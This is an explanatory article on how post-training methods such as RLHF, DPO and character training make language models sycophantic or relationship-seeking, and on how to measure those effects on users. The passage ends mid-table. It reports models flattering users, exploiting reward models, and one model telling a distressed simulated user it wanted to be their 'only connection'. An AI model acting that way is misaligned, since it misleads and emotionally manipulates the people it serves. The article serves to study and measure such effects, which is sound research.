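# How post-training changes what language models do to their users, and how to measure it

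## What is post-training, and what counts as an effect on users?

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text from a large body of general text. It turns the model into an assistant people can talk to. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and answer pleasantly. The same methods can make the model flatter people, run on too long, argue more persuasively or act like a friend. The subject reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. By then, people had begun to ask ChatGPT deeply personal questions, as OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so the manner of its answers mattered as well as their accuracy.

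### From predicting text to answering people

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), pre-training usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of text from web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but does not consistently use it to help people.

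Lambert shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained assistant, wrote that Bush was president that year, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The difference can be larger when the message is a request. According to Fortune (2022), when a user told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might begin writing similar phrases, presumably because such a request was likely to appear in a list of them.

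Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. People or existing models write examples of good replies, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them token by token, using the same computation as pre-training on different text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this step to make InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method much of the field then copied, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

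Writing an ideal reply is slow work, though, and for many requests no single ideal exists. Choosing between two replies is easier. Preference fine-tuning makes use of this by training the model to favour whichever response a rater marked as better. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine responses to one prompt and had them rank the set. From the rankings they trained a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score r. The scores have to predict the raters' choices by this rule:

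P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, raters should pick A half the time, and if A's score is two points higher, they should pick it about 88% of the time.

The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training program shifts the weights towards responses that score higher. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its SFT version, because training on the score alone eventually teaches the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs less computation because it keeps the rule above but drops the separate reward model. It replaces r with the logarithm of the response's probability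 under the current model divided by its probability at the start of this training, multiplied by a constant.

Either way, the model learns what raters chose, whatever their reasons. If raters tend to prefer the longer or more flattering of two answers, the equation does not separate that preference from their judgement of which answer was correct.

Much recent effort has gone into a different kind of reinforcement learning, for tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes an open training recipe that runs SFT, then DPO, then this kind of reinforcement learning, with a fixed rule in place of the learned reward model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, developers who train models for reasoning and agentic work often skip preference tuning. Checking answers this way doesn't reward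 an assistant's manner, so the older stages are the natural place to look for the source of that manner.

Post-training once used little computing power compared with pre-training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data that pre-training had used. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes post-training as a continuing process in which developers revise the preference data, safety policies and reward models. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same product name.

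### The choices that shape a model's manner

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to do the rating, after a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and for skill at spotting harmful output. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each prompt's writer wanted. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists this narrow pool of raters among the method's limitations. Increasingly, the rater is another model. This is cheaper, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the model may pass on its own biases. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, takes all the scores for its RLHF stage from a publicly available reward model and adds no new human labels.

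Raters also need to know what to reward. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they collected training data, but asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used to judge the result. Their evaluation form had a score for overall quality and boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice. It had no box for flattery, so flattery could affect the ratings only through the overall score. Developers can correct for a bias they know about. For example, the *Rufus-Air* recipe lowers the score of responses that are too long. Commercial products combine several such signals. OpenAI's include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written principles, and whether users like it. Developers also choose how much weight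 to give each signal.

In character training, developers write chosen traits into the training data. *Crafting Model Character and Products*, by Lambert, recounts how Anthropic did this for its Claude models, as described by its researcher Amanda Askell. Researchers write down a trait, and the model generates messages to which the trait is relevant, drafts replies and ranks them by how well they express it. Other work at this stage is simpler, such as deleting stock phrases like "Certainly" from the data. The same chapter reports an experiment in which researchers gave one small model several personalities and asked each where to buy steroids. All of them refused, each in its own voice, so a model's manner can change while its decision stays the same. Lambert points out that these methods can instil bad traits as easily as good ones, and that published research had barely covered them by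 mid-2026. Some companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave, but he notes that how hard each company works to make its models comply is a major unknown.

Developers can also train models on ordinary users' reactions. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as a reward signal. The clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the company concedes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". When users click, they know whether they liked the answer, but they may need weeks to find out whether the advice was good.

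### Sycophancy and relationship-seeking

Two traits recur in research on this subject. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating the user more than the facts or good judgement support. Relationship-seeking means acting as a social companion by claiming feelings or shared experience and building closeness.

Suppose a user writes that he is putting his mother's savings into a café, that his sister called him reckless, and that she has never believed in him. A plain assistant might say that the sister has a point about the savings and ask what his mother would live on if the café failed. A sycophantic reply might be: "You're right to trust your instincts. It takes courage to back yourself, and your sister sounds jealous." A relationship-seeking reply might be: "That hurt me to read. We've come a long way with this café, you and I, and I'll always be here." A model can show either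 trait without the other, since only the sycophantic reply endorses his plan and only the relationship-seeking reply claims a bond with him.

Researchers turn such definitions into scoring instructions. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader, a language model that follows a rubric, to score conversations from 1 to 10. Its sycophancy rubric lists excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement. In a 2026 passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic described a classifier that looked for the opposite behaviours: a willingness to push back, hold a position when challenged, praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly. Both methods work best when answers can be checked against facts. Advice about a quarrel with a sister has no factual answer to check against, so the score depends on the grader's own idea of good judgement.

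*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest definition of relationship-seeking. The definition covers human-like cues (humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience) and actions that build a bond, such as gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. Relationship-seeking can be defined separately from sycophancy, but the two tend to rise together. When the researchers shifted a model from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking, its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%.

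### From a training choice to a changed person

A claim that post-training affects users runs through four links:

1. A developer makes a training choice, such as rewarding responses that earn a thumbs-up.
2. The model's responses change. Researchers measure this on text alone, by counting words or grading traits, and need no users to do it.
3. The user's experience during the chat changes. People rate the conversation, rank one model against another or simply talk for longer.
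4. The user is different afterwards, in beliefs, attachment, conduct or well-being. To see this, researchers have to measure people again once the chat is over, sometimes weeks later.

Evidence for one link doesn't establish the next. A grader may detect a change in tone that no reader notices, and people may enjoy a flattering answer but ignore its advice. It would also be a mistake to assume that a conversation had no effect because it seemed unremarkable, since it may still have changed someone's opinion.

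*PRISM-X* covers the first three links in a single experiment. Its researchers trained models on people's preferences, graded the responses and asked 530 participants which model they liked. The session took 52 minutes on average. The researchers warn that the traits people rewarded may do harm in the long run, but their experiment did not test this.

In the steering-vector trial, researchers assigned 2,028 British participants to talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. They set the model's warmth with a steering vector, a direction added to its internal activations as it runs, without using raters or rewards. The trial can therefore show how a warmer model affects people, but not which training choices would produce one. Participants at first found the relationship-seeking versions much more engaging than the cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month, while their sadness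 when the week's conversations ended grew. A single session would have captured the initial appeal but missed both changes. The researchers found no discernible difference on scales of emotional and social health.

Ordinary preference data comes from about that point in the chain. Raters typically judge a response or a short exchange, and their judgments return to the start of the chain as training data. These judgments don't capture the fourth link, so data on it has to be collected separately.

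### What training does not settle

A model's behavior also depends on the text it receives. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions given to the model before the conversation starts, such as to be brief, sound cheerful or adopt a persona. The company can rewrite it quickly without changing the model's weights. Memory carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. In the steering-vector trial, it consisted of summaries of past chats added to the system prompt. Training changes the weights, so its effects remain when those instructions are removed. Lambert reports that a personality created by fine-tuning is more robust than one created by a prompt.

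Users are poor judges of which of these is at work. In that trial, half the participants were randomly given a model with memory. They noticed the feature, rating the AI 84 on average on a 100-point scale of whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33 among the rest, but memory had little effect on most outcomes. Even among people whose model had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13 points more personalised, so users mistook warmth for being remembered. The evidence on commercial products is thinner. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

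The effects of training and prompting can also be hard to separate within one product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with its own system prompt. One reward signal used to train that personality had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5, which never offered it, mentioned goblins even more often. The habit was now in the model's weights, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to suppress it.

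A long conversation can shift a model away from its usual behavior even when its weights, prompt and memory stay fixed. In a test Lambert describes, a program playing a distressed user asked the model at the sixteenth turn whether it could be just the two of them forever. The model replied that it wanted to be the user's "only connection". So if an assistant seems more flattering this month than last, the cause may be new training, a new prompt, a longer memory or a longer conversation, and users can't tell these apart from the outside.

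## How can the effect of a training choice be isolated?

To find out what a warmer model does to its users, researchers can randomly assign each person to a warmer or cooler version of the model and compare how the people are doing afterwards. Sorting existing conversations into warm and cool ones and comparing their users would give a misleading result, because users help to make their own conversations warm or cool.

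### The policy effect

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to put his mother's savings into a café. Let Y be how sure he is of the plan a week later, from 0 to 100. His score would be Y(A) if he talked to version A of the model, which flatters, and Y(B) if he talked to version B, which doesn't. The effect on him of getting A instead of B is Y(A) − Y(B). Nobody can observe this effect, because he has only one of the two conversations.

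The average over many people is within reach. If a random draw decides who talks to which version, the two groups differ only by chance in age, mood, plans and everything else. The gap between their mean scores is then an estimate of

E[Y(A) − Y(B)]

where E stands for the mean over everyone in the study. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, call this the policy effect. By a policy they mean the rule that turns the conversation so far into the chatbot's next message. It can include the model's fine-tuning, its system prompt and its temperature, a setting for how much chance goes into the choice of each token.

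The policy effect includes every effect of getting A rather than B. A flattering model may also write longer answers and keep people talking, and it may answer the same message differently on different days. The policy effect averages over all of this. This is the figure a company needs when choosing which version to release, but it doesn't show whether the praise, the length or something else made people surer of themselves.

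Researchers can randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot, but they can't randomise the conversations that follow. Fresh and Shin imagine two people who both get a deliberately rude chatbot. One, a therapist, soon steers the exchange back to civility. The other, an internet troll, replies with an insult, and the hostility escalates. The transcripts differ because of who these people are, which also affects how they will answer the questionnaire at the end.

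Comparing users who had warm conversations with users who had cool ones can mislead. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, the other half score 40, and the chatbot's warmth changes nobody's score. Lonely people confide more, so 80% of them have warm conversations, compared with 20% of the others. The users with warm conversations will then average 56 and those with cool ones 44. Someone comparing the two groups could wrongly conclude that warmth raises loneliness by 12 points.

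Measuring loneliness beforehand would fix this example, but people also differ in ways no questionnaire covers. Sorting conversations by length has the same problem, since users decide when to stop. Fresh and Shin show that counting the warm messages in each chat, instead of labelling the whole chat, has it too. Warm messages also tend to differ from cool ones in other ways, such as length or emotional intensity, so comparing them also captures those differences.

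Two methods partly solve this problem. Software can randomly choose between a flattering reply and a plain one at a set point in the conversation, such as the fifth turn. This measures the effect of one message at that point, for people whose conversations get that far. Researchers can also use the assigned model version to estimate the effect of warmth on people whose conversations it made warmer. But this works only if the version affects people through warmth alone, and a retrained model rarely changes in just one respect.

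The policy effect itself asks for less. Fresh and Shin list five assumptions, which come to this:

- Everyone in group A really gets version A, and "version A" means one definite thing.
- A person's outcome doesn't depend on which version other people got. Two flatmates who compare answers would break this.
- The assignment has nothing to do with how people would have turned out under either version.
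- Everyone has some chance of getting each version.
- The version stays the same throughout the study. It doesn't learn from earlier participants, and nobody updates it halfway.

Proper randomization determines which participants get which treatment. In studies of AI systems, a more likely problem than faulty assignment is that the model changes during the study. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that a three-month trial could easily have tested two versions of the model.

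### Four ways to make the versions differ

The formula is the same however A and B came to differ, but whether we can learn anything about post-training from the result depends on how the researchers produced the difference.

| How A and B differ | What stays the same | What else may change | What the result says about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained weights | Starting checkpoint, system prompt, interface | Anything else the training step altered, such as length or accuracy | Direct evidence about that step |
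| Steering vector | Weights, system prompt, interface | Traits that move along with the steered one | What the trait does to people, but not which step produces it |
| System prompt | Weights, interface | How firmly the model keeps to the instruction | The same, with a less certain dose |
| Two commercial products | The task and the questionnaire | Pre-training, post-training, prompt, memory, interface, reputation | Very little |

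The most direct test is to train the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) twice, for example once with thumbs-up clicks in the reward and once without, while keeping the rest of the recipe the same. *PRISM-X* changed the weights by training models on people's preferences. However, training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so running the same recipe twice gives two somewhat different models. A trial that compared one model from each of two recipes on ten thousand users would measure the difference between those models very precisely, but it would still have a sample of only one model per recipe. Training several models per recipe solves this problem but multiplies the cost.

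A steering vector lets researchers turn a single trait up or down without changing the model's weights. Kirk and colleagues used one to vary relationship-seeking in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at five strengths, from −1 to +1. They first checked with 297 people that the trait increased linearly with strength while the text stayed coherent. They preferred steering to prompting because it controls the trait more reliably and participants cannot so easily talk the model out of it. To place real products on the same scale, they had an automated grader score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28. This comparison covers only one trait, so two models with the same score could still differ in accuracy, response length or how readily they agree with users.

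Anyone with access to a model can write a system prompt at almost no cost. Prompting a model to flatter users is a good way to learn how people react to flattery in general. It is less useful for studying flattery that results from training, because a model told to "be agreeable" may overdo it in ways that a trained model would not, or stop when the user objects.

Two commercial products differ in nearly everything, including their names. If people who used one feel better after a month than people who used the other, that may help someone choose between the products, but it doesn't show that a training step made the difference. A company can isolate the effect of a training step much better by comparing two versions of its own product, because the interface, the name and usually the pre-training are then the same.

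### Who talks to which model, and for how long

Each person gets one version of the model in a between-subjects study and both versions in a within-subjects study, where stable differences between people cancel out. If people's two scores correlate at 0.5, the within-subjects study needs only a quarter as many people. The within-subjects design works well for quick judgements, such as which of two answers someone prefers, but badly for beliefs and attachments, because the café owner can't forget the first model's advice before he asks the second. Seeing both versions also makes people notice a contrast they would never meet in ordinary use.

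The number of sessions a study needs depends on the outcome it measures. One conversation is enough to study a first impression or an immediate change of opinion. Studying habits, dependence or fading novelty takes weeks, and researchers then have to separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of time passing. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial for this purpose, in which a separate group of 1,506 people talked to a model once and came back a month later.

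The choice of comparison group can double or halve the measured effect. If a flattering model makes people 4 points surer of themselves than a neutral one does, and a model that challenges them makes them 4 points less sure, a trial comparing the two will find a difference of 8 points, and readers can't tell that half of it came from the challenging model. Comparing opposites is a sensible way to find out whether any effect exists, but to learn what a product change would do, researchers need to compare it with the version people would otherwise have had. The steering-vector trial mainly compared all its warm settings with all its cold ones, which differ more than an unsteered model and the median 2025 release do. Its results can't simply be scaled down to that smaller difference, because people liked the moderately warm settings best.

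Comparing chatbot users with a group that has no AI tests whether using the chatbot is better than not using it. The difference between the groups includes the effects of the time people spent with the chatbot, the relief of writing a problem down and whatever they would have done instead. This is the right comparison for claims that chatbots reduce loneliness. A study of training choices needs at least two versions of the model, whether or not it also includes a group without AI.

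Drop-out can bias a comparison even when participants were assigned to groups at random. If people who dislike a cold model quit, the ones who remain will make it look better than it is. In the steering-vector trial, 89% of participants finished the month, and 87% of the one-conversation group came back, which is high for studies of this length. Even so, when 11% of each group is missing, the difference between groups on a 100-point scale could shift by about 11 points in the worst case, where everyone missing from one group would have scored 100 and everyone missing from the other 0. This is unlikely, but many effects in this field are smaller than 11 points, so researchers should report drop-out for each group and try to question the people who left.

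The remaining choice is what to measure. Ratings of the chat take little time or money to collect, and they show whether people liked it. Validated scales, questionnaires that other researchers have already tested, measure things like loneliness or trust more consistently than a single question can. Behavior that requires people to give something up is harder to observe but also harder to fake. Signing a lease for a café is stronger evidence of a man's confidence in it than saying he is 90% sure, because the lease commits him to paying rent. People may also say they will keep using a chatbot, then stop once nobody pays them to use it.

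To compare results across these measures, researchers divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The result is the standardised effect, d. With d = 0.1, the average person in group A scores higher than 54% of group B, and with d = 0.5, higher than 69%. The same difference in points gives a larger d in a group of very similar people, because their scores have a smaller standard deviation.

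### Ratings follow expectations

Trials of chatbots need to be blinded, as drug trials are, because people form an opinion of a model before they type anything. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this on 162 American crowdworkers. Each used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Beforehand, they saw a page giving a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model than the one they would use for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

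Before using their model, people who had read the inflated description rated it higher than people who had read the deflated one, by d = 0.43 for usefulness and ease of use and d = 0.66 for intelligence. Everyone then used their model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them. Morabito and colleagues write that the gap narrowed but did not close, though they report no test of the remaining gap. The study assigned one of the weakest models to two thirds of the oversold group and one of the strongest to two thirds of the undersold group, which would make any lead the oversold group kept more striking.

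They also looked at what correlated with a change of opinion. People's opinions of the model improved if it had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two rating scales) but not if their work had scored well (−0.01 and 0.11). The paper's title rests largely on this comparison, which is weaker than it looks. Asking whether a model met expectations is close to asking whether one's opinion of it has risen. The scores for the work came from an automated grader that agreed modestly with human raters (a rank correlation of 0.30, about the same as between two human raters), and such noise hides real relationships. The effect of the description people read before using the model doesn't have these problems, because they were randomly assigned to read it.

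The descriptions also changed the conversations. In the acronym task, people who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages. Their final answers were also closer to the model's wording, scoring 0.32 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for people who expected a weak model. So if participants in a trial of post-training recognise version A as "the new one", the difference between the groups in both behaviour and ratings reflects the version's reputation as well as its training.

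Both versions of the model should have the same neutral name and interface, and participants should say what they expect before they begin. Blinding can't be perfect, because participants can tell that a model is warm if its first message claims to have missed them. But researchers don't need to tell them that other people are talking to a colder model, and can ask them at the end what they think the study was about.

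### Measuring sycophancy when there is no right answer

A trial of sycophancy also has to establish that version A is more sycophantic than version B. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers had measured sycophancy and found five methods. Some studies told the model about the user and checked whether its answers shifted to suit them. Others asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, put misleading words in the question, or paired a picture with a false statement about it. The rest had another language model label the responses. None of the studies measured whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic. One study employed crowdworkers, but they judged the model's general performance.

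Batzner and colleagues object that sycophancy means trying to win a person's approval, so a claim of sycophancy needs evidence from people. Without that evidence, they recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment". Those tests do leave out human perception, but perception can't be the only standard, because a model that abandons a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it does harm whether or not the user notices. The objection is stronger where there is no answer key, as with the café owner's quarrel with his sister.

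Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, built a questionnaire for such cases. They drew 30 statements about a chatbot from dictionary definitions and earlier research, covering nine possible components of sycophancy. In their first study, 291 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and said how far they agreed with each statement. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. They dropped statements that belonged to no clear group, including those about sincerity, which gave unstable results. After a second study with 291 new readers and different conversations, eight statements remained, in three facets:

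- Uncritical agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to take part.

A third study, with 295 readers, confirmed that three facets described the answers much better than one did. One measure of fit narrowly missed its usual limit until the researchers allowed for the similar wording of two statements.

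To check that the scale measures what it should, Rehani and colleagues used conversations with two chatbots, one prompted to agree and flatter and the other to challenge the user. In the second study, readers rated the flattering chatbot 4.09 out of 5 and the challenging one 2.70 (d = 2.32). The gap was 2.17 for uncritical agreement, 1.85 for obsequiousness and only 0.46 for excitement. In the third study, the overall gap was about 1.57.

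These effects are enormous by the standards of psychology, but they measure how different two sets of transcripts looked to readers, not how much either chatbot changed its users. The prompts also pushed the chatbots in opposite directions, so two ordinary products would differ less. Each reader saw one of only sixteen conversations in each study, a small sample of what chatbots write.

The facets are worth reporting separately because their opposite correlations with trust nearly cancelled out in the total score. Readers who found a chatbot obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies), while readers who found it excited trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). A developer who tracked only the total could remove the flattery people dislike, leave the enthusiasm they trust, and report a less sycophantic model.

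Language models can fill in the questionnaire too. Three of them rated 838 conversations and separated the two chatbots by d = 4.5 to 5.1, at least about twice the effect size from human readers. They placed the chatbots 2.0 to 2.4 points apart, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 points for people. (The paper lists one set of models in its methods and another in its discussion.) An automated grader can therefore tell which of two versions is more sycophantic, but its effect sizes shouldn't be used to estimate what people would perceive.

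The scale answers only part of the objection from Batzner and colleagues, because the people who filled it in were reading someone else's conversation. The café owner himself may see praise for his courage as good sense. Rehani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Until someone tests the scale on people's own chats, a low score from a user may mean either that the model was frank or that the user didn't recognize its flattery.

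### How many people, and what a null result excludes

The size of a study decides which effects it can find. With n people in each group, chance alone makes the measured d vary around the true value with a standard error of about √(2/n). By convention a result counts as statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero (the two-sided 5% test). For an 80% chance of getting there, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. Setting d = 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

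n per group = 15.7 / d²

A study therefore needs about 63 people per group to detect an effect of 0.5, 174 for 0.3 and 1,570 for 0.1. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If 11% of participants are likely to drop out, a study looking for an effect of 0.1 needs to recruit about 1,760 per group. Splitting the 2,028 people in the steering-vector trial evenly over five strengths would put about 400 in each, enough to detect a difference of 0.2 between two strengths on an outcome measured once. Smaller differences require larger groups, which is a reason to pool the warm settings together and the cold settings together, as Kirk and colleagues did.

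Suppose a study with 63 people per group finds no significant difference. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5, a 39% chance of detecting one of 0.3, and only about a 9% chance of detecting one of 0.1. The result is therefore evidence against a medium-sized effect, but almost no evidence against a small one. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, shows this better than the word "significant". With 63 people per group, the interval extends about 0.35 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would exclude only effects larger than 0.35 in either direction. Excluding effects larger than 0.1 would require about 770 people per group and, again, an estimate of zero.

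In the expectation study, for example, Morabito and colleagues conclude that the quality of people's work depended on the model's real capability and not on the description they had read. The effect of the description was not significant (p = 0.28), but their coefficient works out at roughly 0.3 standard deviations in favour of people who read the inflated description over those who read the deflated one, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. The data are therefore consistent with both no effect and a large one.

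Small studies can also exaggerate effects. With 63 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.1, every significant estimate will be at least three times too large in magnitude, and a few will have the wrong sign. When several small trials of a training choice show strong effects and a large trial shows a slight one, the large trial is usually more reliable.

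## Which training steps make a model more agreeable or warmer?

Researchers can trace a change in a model's manner to a training step by asking the checkpoints before and after it the same questions. The step most often suspected is preference fine-tuning. Studies from 2026 show that it can make a model far more agreeable but often doesn't, and that a model can become more agreeable during this step even when nobody rewarded agreement.

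### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

According to the preference account of sycophancy, raters somewhat prefer responses that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and further training pushes the model towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a model more sycophantic.

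They start from the penalty that holds a model near its earlier version during reinforcement learning. Call the weight of that penalty β. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the probability of each response y to a given prompt becomes

new P(y) ∝ old P(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward and ∝ means "proportional to", so the new values still need rescaling to add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty and a strong push towards high rewards. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.) DPO aims at the same solution. Solving the equation for r gives the expression that DPO uses in place of a reward model.

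Suppose the café owner writes that his lease lets him leave whenever he likes, but the lease he pasted in doesn't allow this. Before preference training, the model agrees with him in 40% of its responses and corrects him in 60%. The reward model scores every agreeing response 0.5 higher than every correction, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the weight of agreement by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which gives 0.40 × 7.4 = 2.96. The weight of correction stays at 0.60. The model now agrees with him in 2.96/(2.96 + 0.60), or about 83%, of its responses.

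A reward advantage of 0.5 is modest. It means that raters pick the agreeing response 62% of the time, under the rule that links scores to choices. The trained model agrees more often than that because training favours the higher-scoring response rather than matching the raters' mix of choices. With β at 1, agreement would rise only to 52%. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that had agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7%, even with β at 0.25.

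Real responses don't all earn the same reward, and Shapira and colleagues prove exactly when agreement with a false belief becomes more common. For a single prompt, this happens if and only if

mean of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses > mean of exp(r/β) over correcting responses

where both means cover the responses the model would have given before this training. Over a set of prompts, agreement and exp(r/β) must have a positive covariance on average, once each prompt's covariance has been divided by that prompt's overall mean of exp(r/β).

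When the push is weak, the condition for a single prompt reduces to comparing average rewards, but under a strong push a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 0.3, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 2. Agreement has the lower average reward, 0.2, so a weak push makes it slightly less common. A stronger push, with β at 0.25, raises it from 40% to 98% of responses, even though a developer who checked only the averages would expect it to fall.

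Reward models usually assume that the log-odds of raters choosing one response over another equal the difference between the two rewards. If that holds, agreement earns a higher average reward than correction when the log-odds of raters choosing it are positive on average. Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition. If they chose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten but rejected it 99% of the time in the tenth, the average would be just below zero, and the reward model would learn to favour correction slightly.

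Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when people rate responses to their own prompts, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because those people may share the mistake.

### Do raters and reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement over correction. They took factual questions and added a user's false belief or an objection to the right answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

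They then drew several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, which optimises for the reward without any training. Drawing more responses made the chosen answer more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Optimisation can therefore make a model more truthful or more agreeable. Over the full set of prompts, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its SFT version.

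The evidence on human raters is weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to score the responses in three public datasets of human choices on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In HH-RLHF, which was rated by crowdworkers, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, and the two responses scored the same in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries.

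Excluding ties, the HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time, close to the 62% in the café example. But their preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, and agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy. For moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much raters favor unwarranted agreement therefore seems to depend heavily on who they are and what they think their job is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset full of justified agreement might teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

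When a language model does the rating, its instructions can also introduce bias. The same researchers picked 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic responses. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. So a rubric that emphasises values like empathy can make a model more sycophantic, but the effect was small even with values selected to produce it.

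### Following three models through training

Few developers publish the intermediate checkpoints that would show where sycophancy appears. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three families that do: OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. They ran three existing tests on the main checkpoints of each:

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, then argues against correct answers. The score is the share of correct answers the model gives up.
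- The Perez test describes a user's background and opinion and asks the model to choose between two positions. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice. The score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
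|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
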